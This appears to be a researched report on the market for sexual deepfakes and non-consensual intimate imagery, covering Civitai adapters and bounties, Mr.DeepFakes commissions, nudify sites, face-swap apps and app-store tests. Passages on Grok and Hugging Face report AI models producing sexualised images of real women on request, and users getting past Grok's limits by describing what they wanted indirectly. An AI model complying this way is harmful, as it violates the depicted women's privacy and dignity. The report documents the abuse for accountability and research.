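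Wagner and Cetinic's collection of 40.6 million images from public galleries covers only the small share that users chose to publish. The rules skewed this sample further by discouraging people from posting the images most relevant here. Even so, 9.7% of the 50,843 published images that Wei and colleagues traced to models of actresses carried Civitai's NSFW label.

Wagner and Cetinic also found that the NSFW share of all images published on Civitai rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. This share does not measure NCII, since about half of the site's models carried the tag "character" and a third the tag "anime".

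Even the number of models is incomplete, since people can train an adapter and keep it private. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites Civitai's report that users trained 446,000 adapters on the site in 2024. That is twice the number in its entire public catalogue in January 2025, which had been growing since late 2022 and included adapters trained elsewhere. At least 225,000 of the adapters from 2024 were therefore not on public display. Many may have been failed attempts, and nobody outside the company can say how many depicted real people. Hawkins and colleagues also expected that more deepfake models existed on private computers and in closed groups than they could see.

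### Counts since May 2025

All the main counts predate Civitai's ban of May 2025. The best evidence of how many models there were by then is a list of deleted models that Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media, which contained at least 50,000. That is well above the January total, but not implausible. At December's rate of about 2,400 new models a month, the 34,439 "Celebrity" models would have grown to about 46,000 by the end of May.

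404 Media used the list to look for copies on Hugging Face and found more than 5,000 in July 2025. Hawkins and colleagues had found 197 there seven months earlier. Much of the increase came from users saving Civitai's models from deletion, but the two searches also differed. Hawkins and colleagues searched names and descriptions. The re-uploaded copies had names such as "Test model", so repeating that search on Hugging Face today would miss them. The reporter could find them only by looking up the deleted models on an archive site that linked to the new copies.

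The broadest count since then found far fewer. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight repositories, including Civitai, Hugging Face and Tensor.Art, for image models that openly advertised something the sites' rules prohibit or restrict. By 31 May 2026 they had found 23,947, most of them for making sexual content or copying protected characters. Of the total, 935 were in the category for deepfakes and real people's likenesses. Two companies that sell online access to image models offered 151 of these 935, so customers could use them without downloading anything.

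The difference between the 935 and the 34,439 doesn't show that 97% of the trade had vanished, because Wang and colleagues' search could miss models of real people. They began with 99 search words taken from the sites' policies, such as "nudify", with about ten for each type of prohibited content. Such a search might never find an adapter whose page gives only a woman's name. Their software, which used GPT-5 to classify the search results, also tended to miss people when uploaders used aliases or replaced letters with digits. Wang and colleagues therefore call their total a lower bound.

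Other features of the method raise the number. It counts each version of a model and each copy on another site separately, and it includes models that uploaders first published before the ban. The count of 935 is therefore evidence that openly advertised models of real people were still available a year after Civitai's ban, but it does not measure how many people they depict or how many more models exist under other names.

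These counts largely exclude the newest tools. Wang and colleagues left out models that only edit existing pictures and models that turn text into video. Kamachee and colleagues compared how often ten families of open-weight video models appeared in SFW and NSFW searches. On Civitai and an archive of its models, Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the NSFW results and 41% of the SFW ones. This indicates which base models people prefer for adult video. The search results do not show whether a video model depicts anyone real, so the researchers had to assume that people who make NCII have the same preferences.

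## What do people pay others to make?

On Civitai, people who paid for custom work mostly wanted adapters. Nearly half of their public requests were for NSFW material, and about one in 15 was for the likeness of a real person, usually a woman. The average reward was less than six dollars. Buyers of sexual deepfake videos on Mr.DeepFakes offered far more. After that site closed in May 2025, people kept requesting such material elsewhere.

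### How a bounty works

A Civitai member can post a bounty when she wants something she lacks the time or skill to make, such as an adapter that imitates 1950s railway posters. She writes a title and description, chooses a file type and adds reference images. She also sets a deadline and offers a reward in Buzz, which cost $1 per 1,000.

Other members submit competing entries, and onlookers can like the request or comment on it. The makers of one or more winning entries receive the Buzz, which they can spend on the site. A bounty expires if its deadline passes without an award. Tensor.Art and PixAI, two comparable sites, had no formal system of this kind.

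### Mostly adapters, increasingly adult

For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer collected 4,847 public bounties that members posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. About 84% ended in an award. Members requested an adapter in 2,984 bounties (62%) and an image in 1,475 (30%). The rest included requests for complete models, videos and training datasets.

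Most requesters were therefore offering money for a reusable tool, not a finished picture.

NSFW requests made up 48% of bounties, and fictional characters were the next largest theme, at 30%. The researchers first used Civitai's own image ratings, which run from PG to XXX. They classed a bounty as NSFW if any of its reference images was rated R or higher, reasoning that one explicit example shows what the requester will accept. That applied to 43% of bounties, and 17% had at least one image rated XXX. Because a request with tame images can still have an explicit description, the researchers then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, sort the remaining bounties by theme, which identified the rest of the NSFW requests.

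By September 2024, more than half of weekly requests were NSFW, and the share kept rising in the following months. Over the whole period, videos had the highest share, with 69% of requests being NSFW, compared with 47% for adapters.

The 48% is probably a high estimate of the pornographic share. Civitai's R rating covers graphic violence as well as partial nudity, and when the researchers ran OpenAI's moderation software on the 4,704 bounties that had images, it flagged sexual content in 1,092 (23%). The software's NSFW labels matched Civitai's for 77% of these bounties, or 84% if R counted as safe.

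NSFW bounties paid $6.00 on average and SFW bounties $5.30. The 70-cent difference is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about $10. The NSFW bounties totaled about $13,800 and the SFW ones about $13,500. Civitai's income in 2024 alone was about $2.1 million, so bounties were a very small part of the site's economy.

Both totals are rough. Comments on some bounties suggest that requesters also paid entrants unofficially. Ghosh and colleagues had no record of those payments, so they treat their figures as lower bounds. But the totals may also be too high. Dividing them by the averages gives about 4,850 bounties, which is all of them, so the figures appear to include rewards on bounties that expired without a winner.

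The rewards were low for skilled work, even with some side payments. A winner who also published the adapter could earn more through Civitai's compensation schemes.

### Requests for real people

When bounties began in 2023, members immediately used them to request deepfakes of real people. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many of the early requests were for celebrities and social media influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a private person with no significant public presence online. An Instagram influencer who learned that she was the subject of another bounty told the reporter she did not know what she could do about it.

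Ghosh and colleagues later confirmed 323 requests for real people, or 6.7% of their collection. Actors and actresses were by far the largest group, followed by influencers and adult performers.

| Person requested | SFW bounties | NSFW bounties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 266 | 23 | 289 |
| Man | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| Non-binary person | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Several people, or unspecified | 2 | 0 | 2 |
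| All | 299 | 24 | 323 |

The low NSFW count partly reflects how the researchers searched. For bounties with safe-for-work images, GPT-4.1 examined the title, description and images. It refuses to process very explicit images, so for bounties with NSFW images the researchers gave it only the text. They also instructed it to answer "no" if the text named nobody. This search would miss a bounty from a man who posted photographs of his former girlfriend and asked for an adapter of "this woman". The search was therefore weakest at finding requests for private people, whom requesters have little reason to name because strangers wouldn't recognize the names.

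In the two searches, about 10.9% of the bounties with tame images were for real people, compared with 1.1% of those with NSFW images. Some of the gap is probably genuine, because Civitai's rules discouraged explicit pictures in bounties for real people. The study cannot show how many NSFW requests for real people it missed, but there would have been about 228 instead of 24 if the rate had been the same in both groups.

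The SFW count may also include some sexual requests. GPT-4.1 checked for real people before it checked for adult text, and the researchers gave each bounty only one theme. A request with tame pictures and a sexual description of an actress could therefore count as an SFW deepfake.

GPT-4.1 flagged 346 bounties as possible deepfake requests. One person checked them all and rejected 23 that did not target a real person, leaving 323. The researchers used a single checker to limit exposure to disturbing material, so borderline cases got no second opinion. The checker did not look for requests that GPT-4.1 had missed, so 323 is best read as a minimum.

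### Were a few people behind most of the requests?

If a handful of accounts had posted most of the deepfake requests, Civitai could have stopped much of the demand by watching or banning those accounts. To measure this, Ghosh and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists usually apply to incomes. It is 0 when everyone posts the same number of requests and approaches 1 when one person posts nearly all of them:

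G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here n is the number of people and xᵢ is the number of requests that person i posted. The top of the fraction adds up the differences between every pair of people, counting each pair twice.

Suppose three people post one bounty each and a fourth posts five, for a total of eight. The fourth person's count differs by four from each of the others, whose counts are equal. Counting each pair twice, the differences add up to 6 × 4 = 24. The denominator is 2 × 4 people × 8 bounties = 64, so the Gini coefficient, G, is 24/64, or about 0.38. If the fourth person posts seven bounties instead of five, G rises to 36/80, or 0.45.

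The real results cover almost the same range:

| Type of bounty | Gini coefficient | Share posted by the most active fifth of requesters |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 0.45 | 56% |
| SFW | 0.41 | 53% |
| NSFW | 0.37 | 49% |

Deepfake requests were slightly more concentrated than the others. The difference was about as large as the change from five bounties to seven in the example. The deepfake figure is based on only 323 requests, so a few busy accounts could have shifted it. The categories overlap, since every deepfake bounty is also either SFW or NSFW.

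The least active 80% of requesters posted 44% of the deepfake bounties. Moderators might have prioritized their reviews better by watching frequent requesters more closely, but much of the demand came from people who asked only once or a few times.

### The real-person notice

Civitai displayed a notice on some bounties for content depicting real people. Under the notice, members could make only work-safe images for non-commercial use, and the person depicted, or a legal representative, could request removal. Civitai has not published how it decided which bounties got the notice. It may have relied on automatic detection, requesters' declarations, or both.

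The notice appeared on 85.6% of the SFW deepfake requests and 58.3% of the NSFW ones, where the risk of abuse was most obvious. The NSFW figure is based on only 24 bounties, 14 of which had the notice, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 76%. Even the top of that range is below 85.6%, so Civitai probably applied the notice less often to NSFW requests, though the size of the gap is uncertain. The interval doesn't account for NSFW deepfake requests that the text search missed.

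A notice was little help to the person in the pictures unless she saw it, because only she or her representative could request removal and nothing in the bounty process required anyone to contact her. Some of these bounties were posted after August 2024, when Civitai banned all requests for real people.

### Commissioned videos on Mr.DeepFakes

Mr.DeepFakes ran a more specialised market. Han, Li and colleagues (*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, 2024) collected its public posts in October and November 2023 and found 830 paid requests for videos and 411 requests for free ones. Buyers described the video they wanted and often linked to films or social media accounts where a seller could find pictures of the woman's face. In a sample of 263 requests, about 12% of buyers offered private material or material they had assembled themselves, such as videos they had taken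 of a musician at her concerts.

Sellers answered nearly 95% of the paid requests, with a median wait of 16 hours, compared with five days for free requests. Some sellers treated the forum as a steady source of customers, and one replied to 531 requests. Over 90% of the 707 buyers made only one public request, perhaps because they dealt with their chosen seller privately afterwards.

| | Civitai bounties | Paid requests on Mr.DeepFakes |
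|---|---|---|
| Usual product | An adapter or image | A finished video |
| Share for adult material | 48% NSFW | 96% |
| Average price | $6.00 for NSFW work, $5.30 for SFW | $87.50 |
| How people agreed on the price | The requester posted a reward in advance | Buyer and seller mostly negotiated in private |

The $87.50 average is much less reliable than Civitai's figures because it comes from only 58 posts that mentioned a price. The prices ranged from $1 to $1,500, but neither extreme was typical. The $1 offer was for a one-minute video with restrictions on its content. The $1,500 figure was a moderator's guess at what a film-effects professional would charge for a scene he thought AI could not produce. Moderators warned buyers that anything below about $50 would be poor work, but some moderators sold videos themselves and had an interest in keeping prices up.

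The two sites sold different products, so the price gap does not mean that a deepfake was 15 times as expensive on Mr.DeepFakes. A video seller had to find suitable footage, match a face to it and correct the result, and the buyer received one video. A Civitai winner delivered a small file, which the buyer then used to make the pictures. Buyers on Mr.DeepFakes also paid more for difficult camera angles and for several people in one video. They paid more for male targets too, because sellers had fewer ready-made collections of men's faces.

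Han and colleagues also studied the reasons buyers gave. Nearly a quarter of the sampled requests explicitly mentioned sexual pleasure. Some buyers wanted to humiliate the woman, including one who thought a video might humble her. In 7% of requests, the buyer presented the commission as a service to other members, often because nobody had yet made a video of that woman. Buyers wrote these posts partly to attract a seller, so the stated reasons are an incomplete guide to their motives.

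The site awarded trusted badges to creators who could show that they made their own videos. Applicants had to describe their methods and have at least three videos on the site. The badge was evidence of a seller's skill, not of consent from anyone in the videos, and sellers who had it could upload videos without moderation.

### Claims of consent

A few Civitai requesters said they had the right to ask. Ghosh and colleagues found three bounties in which the requester claimed to be the person in the pictures. Two were SFW, and the discussion of the third suggested that the requester would accept NSFW results. In a fourth case, other members publicly questioned the ethics of the request, and the requester replied that the bounty was acceptable because the woman in the reference images was his wife.

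Nobody on the site could tell whether these claims were true. Photographs didn't prove them, since a husband, a former partner or a stranger with access to someone's social media account might all have plenty. Being married to someone also doesn't mean she has agreed. Civitai gave the person in the pictures no way to confirm that she had agreed, so members had to decide whether to trust the requester.

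Mr.DeepFakes had the same problem. Its rules allowed only celebrities, but eight of the sampled requests were openly for people who were not celebrities. One buyer wanted a video of a girl he liked, and another wanted one of his partner. Moderators left both requests up, and sellers with trusted badges replied to both. The second buyer later thanked a seller for delivering the video within a week from a few photographs.

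Another buyer asked for a deepfake of himself and promised to provide consent. A moderator told him that some creators would want proof of his identity before starting. Others evidently would not, so a buyer who lied about his identity could keep asking until he found a creator who didn't check. The moderator also warned that nothing would prevent the seller from posting the finished video elsewhere, so even someone who had agreed to a private video could lose control of it.

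### After Mr.DeepFakes closed

The operators of Mr.DeepFakes blamed its closure on missing data and the loss of its service provider, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). They also said in the closing notice that they would not relaunch and that any site claiming to be a successor was fake.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether activity fell on three other forums. A week before the closure, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing NCII, so the researchers treated the two events as one shock. For each forum, they combined other pornographic sections into a weighted average that had closely tracked the deepfake section before the shock, and used it to estimate how busy the deepfake section would have been without the shock.

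Activity rose above the estimate on all three forums. On one, which the researchers did not name, the deepfake section gained about 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week. The adult request board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation, gained about 3,294 posts a week. On the third forum, posts tagged "AI-generated" rose by about 103 a week, but those tagged "fakes" or "celebrities" did not change significantly.

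The evidence that activity did not fall is stronger than the evidence that the closure caused the increase. On the first forum, posts started rising in mid-March, well before either event. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, which makes the weeks around the closure hard to interpret. The researchers could also compare the request board with only nine other 4chan sections, too few for the result to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance.

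The public paid markets were small compared with 4chan's request board. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts from the board and judged that 86.1% were requests for fake sexual images of someone. At that rate, the board's 42,234 threads over 48 weeks included about 36,000 such requests, compared with 323 confirmed requests for real people on Civitai in more than 15 months. Most of the 4chan requests appeared to concern private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. Other users made the images and posted them in reply.

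People also shared the tools on 4chan. In *It Takes a Forum*, Butler (2026) found 156 adapters targeting 141 female celebrities in 165 days of posts there between June and November 2025. A Civitai member might once have offered a bounty for a file like these.

People now sell some of this work on ordinary freelance sites. Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman examined Fiverr in November 2025 for *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*. Freelancers on the site sell services such as logo design at fixed prices. Fiverr prohibits sexual content and deepfakes, but the researchers confirmed 593 listings for adult AI work. One in five of these listings offered to train a custom model or adapter. One seller charged $15 for a basic package, accepted a reference photograph and asked customers to message privately for adult versions.

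The researchers classed 82.8% of the 593 listings as offering features that could produce deepfakes, such as face swaps or work from a customer's photograph. That figure measures what sellers could do, and many of them advertised invented models for customers to promote on OnlyFans or Instagram. The researchers bought nothing, so they could not test how many sellers would accept a photograph of a real woman without asking who she was.

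Three-quarters of these sellers had joined Fiverr in 2025, compared with 28% in its mainstream AI categories. New arrivals peaked in July, August and November, and Dawoud and colleagues suggest that the closure of Mr.DeepFakes may have sent some of them to Fiverr. A simpler possibility is that Fiverr regularly removes sellers who break its rules, so most of those still visible at any time are recent arrivals. Fewer than half of the adult listings had made a sale, so many newcomers had yet to find a customer.

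## How do hosted tools and nudify apps reach people with no technical skill?

Someone who can't train an adapter, and doesn't want to hire a stranger, can upload a photograph to a web page or phone app and press a button. The software may be a free demonstration on Hugging Face, a chatbot on a social network, a website that sells fake nudes for credits, or a photo editor from Apple's or Google's app store. People find these tools through ordinary searches, links and advertisements. Many also have innocent uses, so figures for visitors, downloads and revenue can greatly overstate the abuse.

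### Free tools on Hugging Face

Anyone can use Hugging Face's Spaces for free in a browser. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, ran three experiments on Spaces for a study it published in July 2026.

To look for filters, the researchers first collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories on 25 June 2026, up to 100 from each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these showed evidence of output moderation, and none checked the visitor's prompt or photograph. The few with a filter typically used a free safety checker made for Stable Diffusion, which withholds a picture if it detects explicit content.

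This audit covered only the code written by each Space's author. Some Spaces may pass requests to another company's server, which can apply its own filter, and some models are trained to refuse. So the other 97% of Spaces would not necessarily have produced a nude.

The second experiment tested whether the models themselves would refuse. The researchers took the models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face and gave each one an AI-generated picture of a woman with a plainly worded request to undress her. Seven of the nine complied. One request to each of nine models can't establish a failure rate for the whole platform, and the two that refused might have complied with different wording. But people looking for an image editor on Hugging Face were likely to come across these models because the Spaces that used them ranked highest.

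For the third experiment, AI Forensics set up decoy image-editing Spaces that recorded what visitors submitted and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week, the decoys collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. The approximate numbers below are calculated from the percentages AI Forensics published.

| Submissions to the decoy Spaces | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
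| All | 100% | 1,081 |
| Sexual requests | 73% of all | 789 |
| Requests to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph | 83% of sexual requests (61% of all) | 655 |
| Those requests in which the person was a woman | 95% of the 655 | 622 |
| Sexual requests that targeted a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of submissions. Most of the others showed ordinary-looking people, but the researchers could not tell how many were real. Requests involving invented adults would not count as attempts to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), so the decoys recorded at most 655 such attempts.

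A language model sorted the submissions, and the researchers checked a subset of its labels by hand. To protect visitors' privacy, they recorded no identifying information, so they could not count individual visitors. Someone who saw the error message and resubmitted a reworded request might be counted several times. If people who wanted nudes were more persistent than people who wanted a background removed, the 73% overstates their share of visitors.

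AI Forensics considers the 73% a lower bound because it did not advertise its Spaces as NSFW. That is reasonable for Spaces that do advertise adult content, but less convincing for image editors in general, since a well-known photo restoration tool may attract different users from a new, unlabelled one. The experiment is still the best direct evidence of what people ask such tools to do, because earlier studies had to infer this from tags and descriptions.

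Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent, but AI Forensics found posts on the site in which users compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face. AI Forensics shared its findings with Hugging Face before publication and incorporated some of the feedback. It published no reply from the company, and neither did Engadget in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. In August, AI Forensics said it had built a prototype that could find such Spaces automatically.

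### Grok on X

In late December 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar tool available to everyone on X when it launched an image-altering feature in its chatbot, Grok. Users tagged Grok under a woman's photograph, and it posted the altered picture in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) describes threads in which the requests became steadily more degrading. Some requests did not involve nudity, including one to dress a woman in a niqab.

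The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, but it also included images of men and children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group used AI-assisted analysis to classify 20,000 of Grok's pictures and judged 12,995, or 65%, to be sexualised. It then applied that share to all 4.6 million pictures Grok made in that period.

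If the group chose its sample at random, the sampling error in the 65% figure would be less than one percentage point. The definition of "sexualised" has a much larger effect, because it included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Musk reposted bikini pictures of himself and others, so some pictures that met the definition had willing subjects. The group did not assess consent, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The 3 million is therefore a count of sexualised pictures, an unknown but probably large share of which were NCII.

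The group also estimated that about 23,000 of the pictures sexualised children. This figure is less precise because it rests on only about 100 pictures in the sample. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of those sampled pictures were still on X on 15 January. Even when X had removed a post, people with the picture's direct address could still open the picture.

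X first limited use of the feature in replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could use it there but didn't change what a subscriber could make. On 14 January xAI added safeguards against undressing. The January changes also blocked such edits where they were illegal and barred users from putting real people into revealing clothing.

Those later changes appear to have worked in public replies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for requests to alter a woman's clothing or appearance and found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most of them from late December to 11 January. By the time of its research, Grok appeared to have stopped producing the requested images, but people kept asking, with over 33,000 posts in February and 15,000 in March. Sexualised pictures that Grok had made in December were still on the site in late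 March.

In June, *WIRED* reported that xAI was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of prominent women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, says the reporters found dozens of pictures and videos linked to Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. Some looked like photographs, and one of the women was the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Users had got past the new limits by describing what they wanted indirectly.

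Dozens of examples show that the safeguards could fail, but not how often they did. Canada's privacy commissioner said in preliminary findings that he had yet to see evidence that the new limits worked. The legal consequences continued into late November, when Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

### What nudify sites offer

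The tools people misused on Hugging Face and X had other purposes, but nudify sites exist to sell fake nudes. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examines these sites from an ordinary customer's point of view. The researchers found 24 sites through campaign groups' lists and articles that ranked the "top" apps. Four had disappeared by July 2024, and the researchers went through the other 20 page by page, from the first screen to the account deletion options.

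The researchers uploaded no photographs because they thought it unethical to give anyone's picture to these businesses. Their findings therefore describe what the sites advertised, which may be more than the sites delivered.

Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women in images. Eighteen of these offered to do it automatically, and one sold the work of human "experts" who used AI tools. The remaining site swapped faces. Nine sites also offered to show the person in a sexual act, and five could change her clothes, for example into lingerie.

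Five nudify sites sold their best customers access to an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A customer could use it to open another nudify site or a chat bot without running a model themselves. Shutting down the new site would not affect the original service.

The sites required little of their users. Ten of the 20 told users they needed the consent of the person in the picture, but only seven showed this before generating an image. The other three put it only in their terms of service. Seven sites required the person in the picture to be an adult, also only in their terms. Fourteen asked users to confirm their own age, but five of those displayed nude images first.

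Signing up was easy. Twelve sites accepted a Google account, three accepted an Apple account, and four let people start generating images without logging in. A year later, Indicator found that almost the same share of sites offered Google sign-in.

In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, using a broader definition, found 181 websites that would turn a photograph of a real person into sexual content, including face-swappers and general image editors that lacked safeguards. Together the sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month, and the largest drew 9 million. The total probably counts people once for each site they used, and some visitors to the general editors will not have been looking for sexual content. Of the 163 sites that British users could open, two verified that visitors were adults.

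An earlier count by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found 24 million visitors to 34 providers in one month of 2023. Comparing that total with the 40.1 million can't show how fast the market grew, because the later search covered five times as many sites and more kinds of tool.

### Credits, subscriptions and commissions

Most nudify sites give new users between one and five free pictures and then charge for more. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that pictures typically cost 10 to 50 cents each when bought with credits, and that subscriptions typically cost $10 to $20 a month. A nudify site's customer gets a cruder picture than someone who commissions one on a forum or posts a bounty, but pays less than a dollar and doesn't have to wait for another person to make it.

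Many operators also pay other people to find customers. An affiliate scheme gives each promoter a personal link and a share of what people spend after clicking it. At least 12 of the 181 sites had pages for such schemes. One claimed to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions, at rates of up to 40%. If so, its promoters had brought in at least $6.5 million in sales, but the site had good reason to exaggerate because it used the claim to recruit more promoters. Ordinary users received smaller rewards, and some said on TikTok that they earned free credits for each video they posted about a tool.

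Card firms prohibit much of what these businesses sell, which makes it harder for them to take payments. Researchers found the names or branding of Square on 39 of the 181 sites, PayPal on 20 and Visa on 19, but did not check whether the sites could take payments through those firms. When they examined 28 of the busier sites, they found card payments passing through cryptocurrency intermediaries, so a customer might see a familiar checkout page while the card company had little indication of what the payment was for.

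Cloudflare served 104 of the 181 sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue does not suggest that Cloudflare or the other mainstream suppliers knew how these customers used their services.

There are fewer businesses than sites. The researchers examined 28 sites closely and linked many of them to common operators through shared icons, contact addresses and other technical traces. These operators often ran other sites under different names, which can help them reach different groups of customers and keep operating if one site goes offline. Registration records hid the owners of 80% of the domains. One of the busiest sites had company registrations in both England and Belize, and its terms of service were under Estonian law.

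Telegram, a messaging app, offers an even simpler route. A user sends a photograph to a bot, an automated account, and receives the altered picture in the same chat. The researchers identified at least 36 bots dedicated to this, with prices starting at about $1. Some bots accept Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores, so the two companies process the payment without seeing what the Stars will buy. Operators often use a bot's description to tell customers where to find a replacement if Telegram removes it. None of the bots the researchers examined enforced its own rules on age or consent.

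### How customers find them

The ten most popular sites received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue used data from the traffic-measurement firm SimilarWeb to trace where the visits came from:

| Source of visit | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, for example from a bookmark or typed address | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
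| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

Direct visits suggest that many people already knew the site and were coming back, although traffic firms also count visits of unknown origin as direct. The small figure for advertising understates its role in bringing in new customers, because a customer who first arrives through an advertisement and then returns directly ten times adds one visit to the last row of the table and ten to the first.

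Search engines are the easiest way to find nudify tools. A simple search on Google, Bing or Yahoo returned links to them on the first page, usually through articles that listed the "best" ones. Some of these articles appeared on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. By contrast, all six chatbots that the researchers tested, including Grok, refused to provide such a list.

YouTube sent 1.8 million visits to the ten sites, more than any other social network, followed by X with 1.3 million. On X, 3,674 accounts posted links to a single tool more than 7,000 times in six months, often with identical wording and under photographs of women in swimwear.

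Ads for nudify apps have kept appearing on Facebook and Instagram, although Meta, which owns both, promised in June 2025 to stop them. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted at least 4,431 ads from 4 December 2025 into January 2026, which led to just 13 websites and six apps. Some of the services apparently never delivered the promised pictures, which suggests that scammers had copied the nudifiers' ads. The number of ads is therefore a poor measure of how many working tools exist.

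### Ordinary apps that make fake nudes

People tend to assume that Apple or Google has checked the apps in its store, so a tool there has an advantage over one on an obscure website. Both stores prohibit nudify apps. In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found plenty of apps with "undress" or "nudify" in their descriptions, but by June it found that they had largely disappeared from search results. Apps that don't mention nudity are much harder to find and remove.

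In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) studied face-swap apps, which their makers usually advertise as a way to amuse friends. The researchers searched both app stores for "face swap", collected 420 apps and tested the 155 that worked and let users supply both the face and the body picture. In each app, they tried to put four AI-generated faces onto four AI-generated nude bodies. The pictures varied by sex and skin tone because nudity detectors can perform differently on different people.

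| Result | Apps | Share of the 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed nude face swaps without restriction | 109 | 70% |
| Refused some attempts | 16 | 10% |
| Refused every attempt | 30 | 19% |

Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* gives the number of partly safe apps. In Apple's store, 80% of the tested apps allowed every swap, compared with 59% in Google's. None of the 155 apps was described as a nudify app, so a reviewer who read only the descriptions would have missed them all.

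The 70% figure applies only to apps that accept any two pictures. The researchers excluded 50 apps that offered only the developer's own scenes and 21 that worked only on video. They also excluded many that had no face-swap function, had disappeared from the store or didn't run. The excluded apps could be safer or less safe than those tested. The test also required the user to supply a nude picture, which isn't necessary with nudify sites or image-editing models.

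In the study, 30 apps blocked every attempt while still offering face swaps, which shows that adding a filter is practical. Most developers had either no filter or one that failed.

### Tests with a 13-year-old's accounts

In *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (19 October 2026), the US watchdog group Tech Transparency Project tested whether the two companies' app stores kept nudify apps away from children. The group created two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy and turned on parental controls for one account in each pair. It then searched for 14 terms and tried the first 15 apps that each search returned. The testers uploaded AI-generated pictures of women and asked each app to undress them or swap their faces onto a naked body.

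The accounts had access to 135 apps that the Project classed as nudify apps. Parental controls made little difference, because Apple and Google both base their stores' age ratings on what developers say about their own apps. Accounts with parental controls needed a parent's approval for downloads, but the parent would often have seen the app rated suitable for a teenager. Both stores also showed the accounts ads for nudify apps. When Apple or Google removed an app during the investigation, the copy on the test phone kept working.

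Both stores blocked the most explicit search terms, including "nudify" and "undress", so the 135 apps came from searches such as "face swap", "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator". Many people use such apps to retouch portraits or animate pictures. The Project established that the apps could produce sexual images of a woman and that a child could download the apps, but it did not measure how many customers used them to make such images.

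Apple said it prohibits nudify apps and removes developers who add such features after review. It tightened its written rules three days after the Project contacted it. Google said it had suspended apps that broke its rules and restricted related searches.

### A network of disguised apps

Two weeks later, *WIRED* reported that developers had deliberately hidden sexual features in a network of more than 400 connected apps and domains that posed as pet-portrait makers, language tutors and fitness coaches. According to Patel (2026), in *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds*, the apps could show app-store reviewers an innocent version and later open a generator of explicit deepfakes for some users. The developers controlled the change remotely, so even a thorough reviewer might still have found nothing wrong. Some of the templates depicted sexual assault.

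Paul Bouchaud, who led the AI Forensics study of Hugging Face, attributed the network to a single commercial operator that promoted it with tens of thousands of ads on Meta's platforms. *WIRED* reported that hundreds of the ads contained AI-generated CSAM. Gangwar (2026) says in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that the investigators traced the apps to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong, which removed signs of its connection to them after *WIRED* contacted it.

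Apple blamed the developers, saying the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them. It removed 19 after receiving details of the investigation, and Google had already removed most of those in its store. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising. Similar apps and advertisements were still appearing as *WIRED* finished its work.

The disguised apps that researchers could measure had few downloads. In September 2026 they found 27 on Google Play with a little over 350,000 downloads in total, an average of about 13,000 each. The Tech Transparency Project's 135 apps averaged about 41 million. A threat of removal should have more effect on the developer of a popular photo editor, who has a legitimate business to protect, than on an operator with hundreds of disposable apps, who can lose several at a time and keep going.

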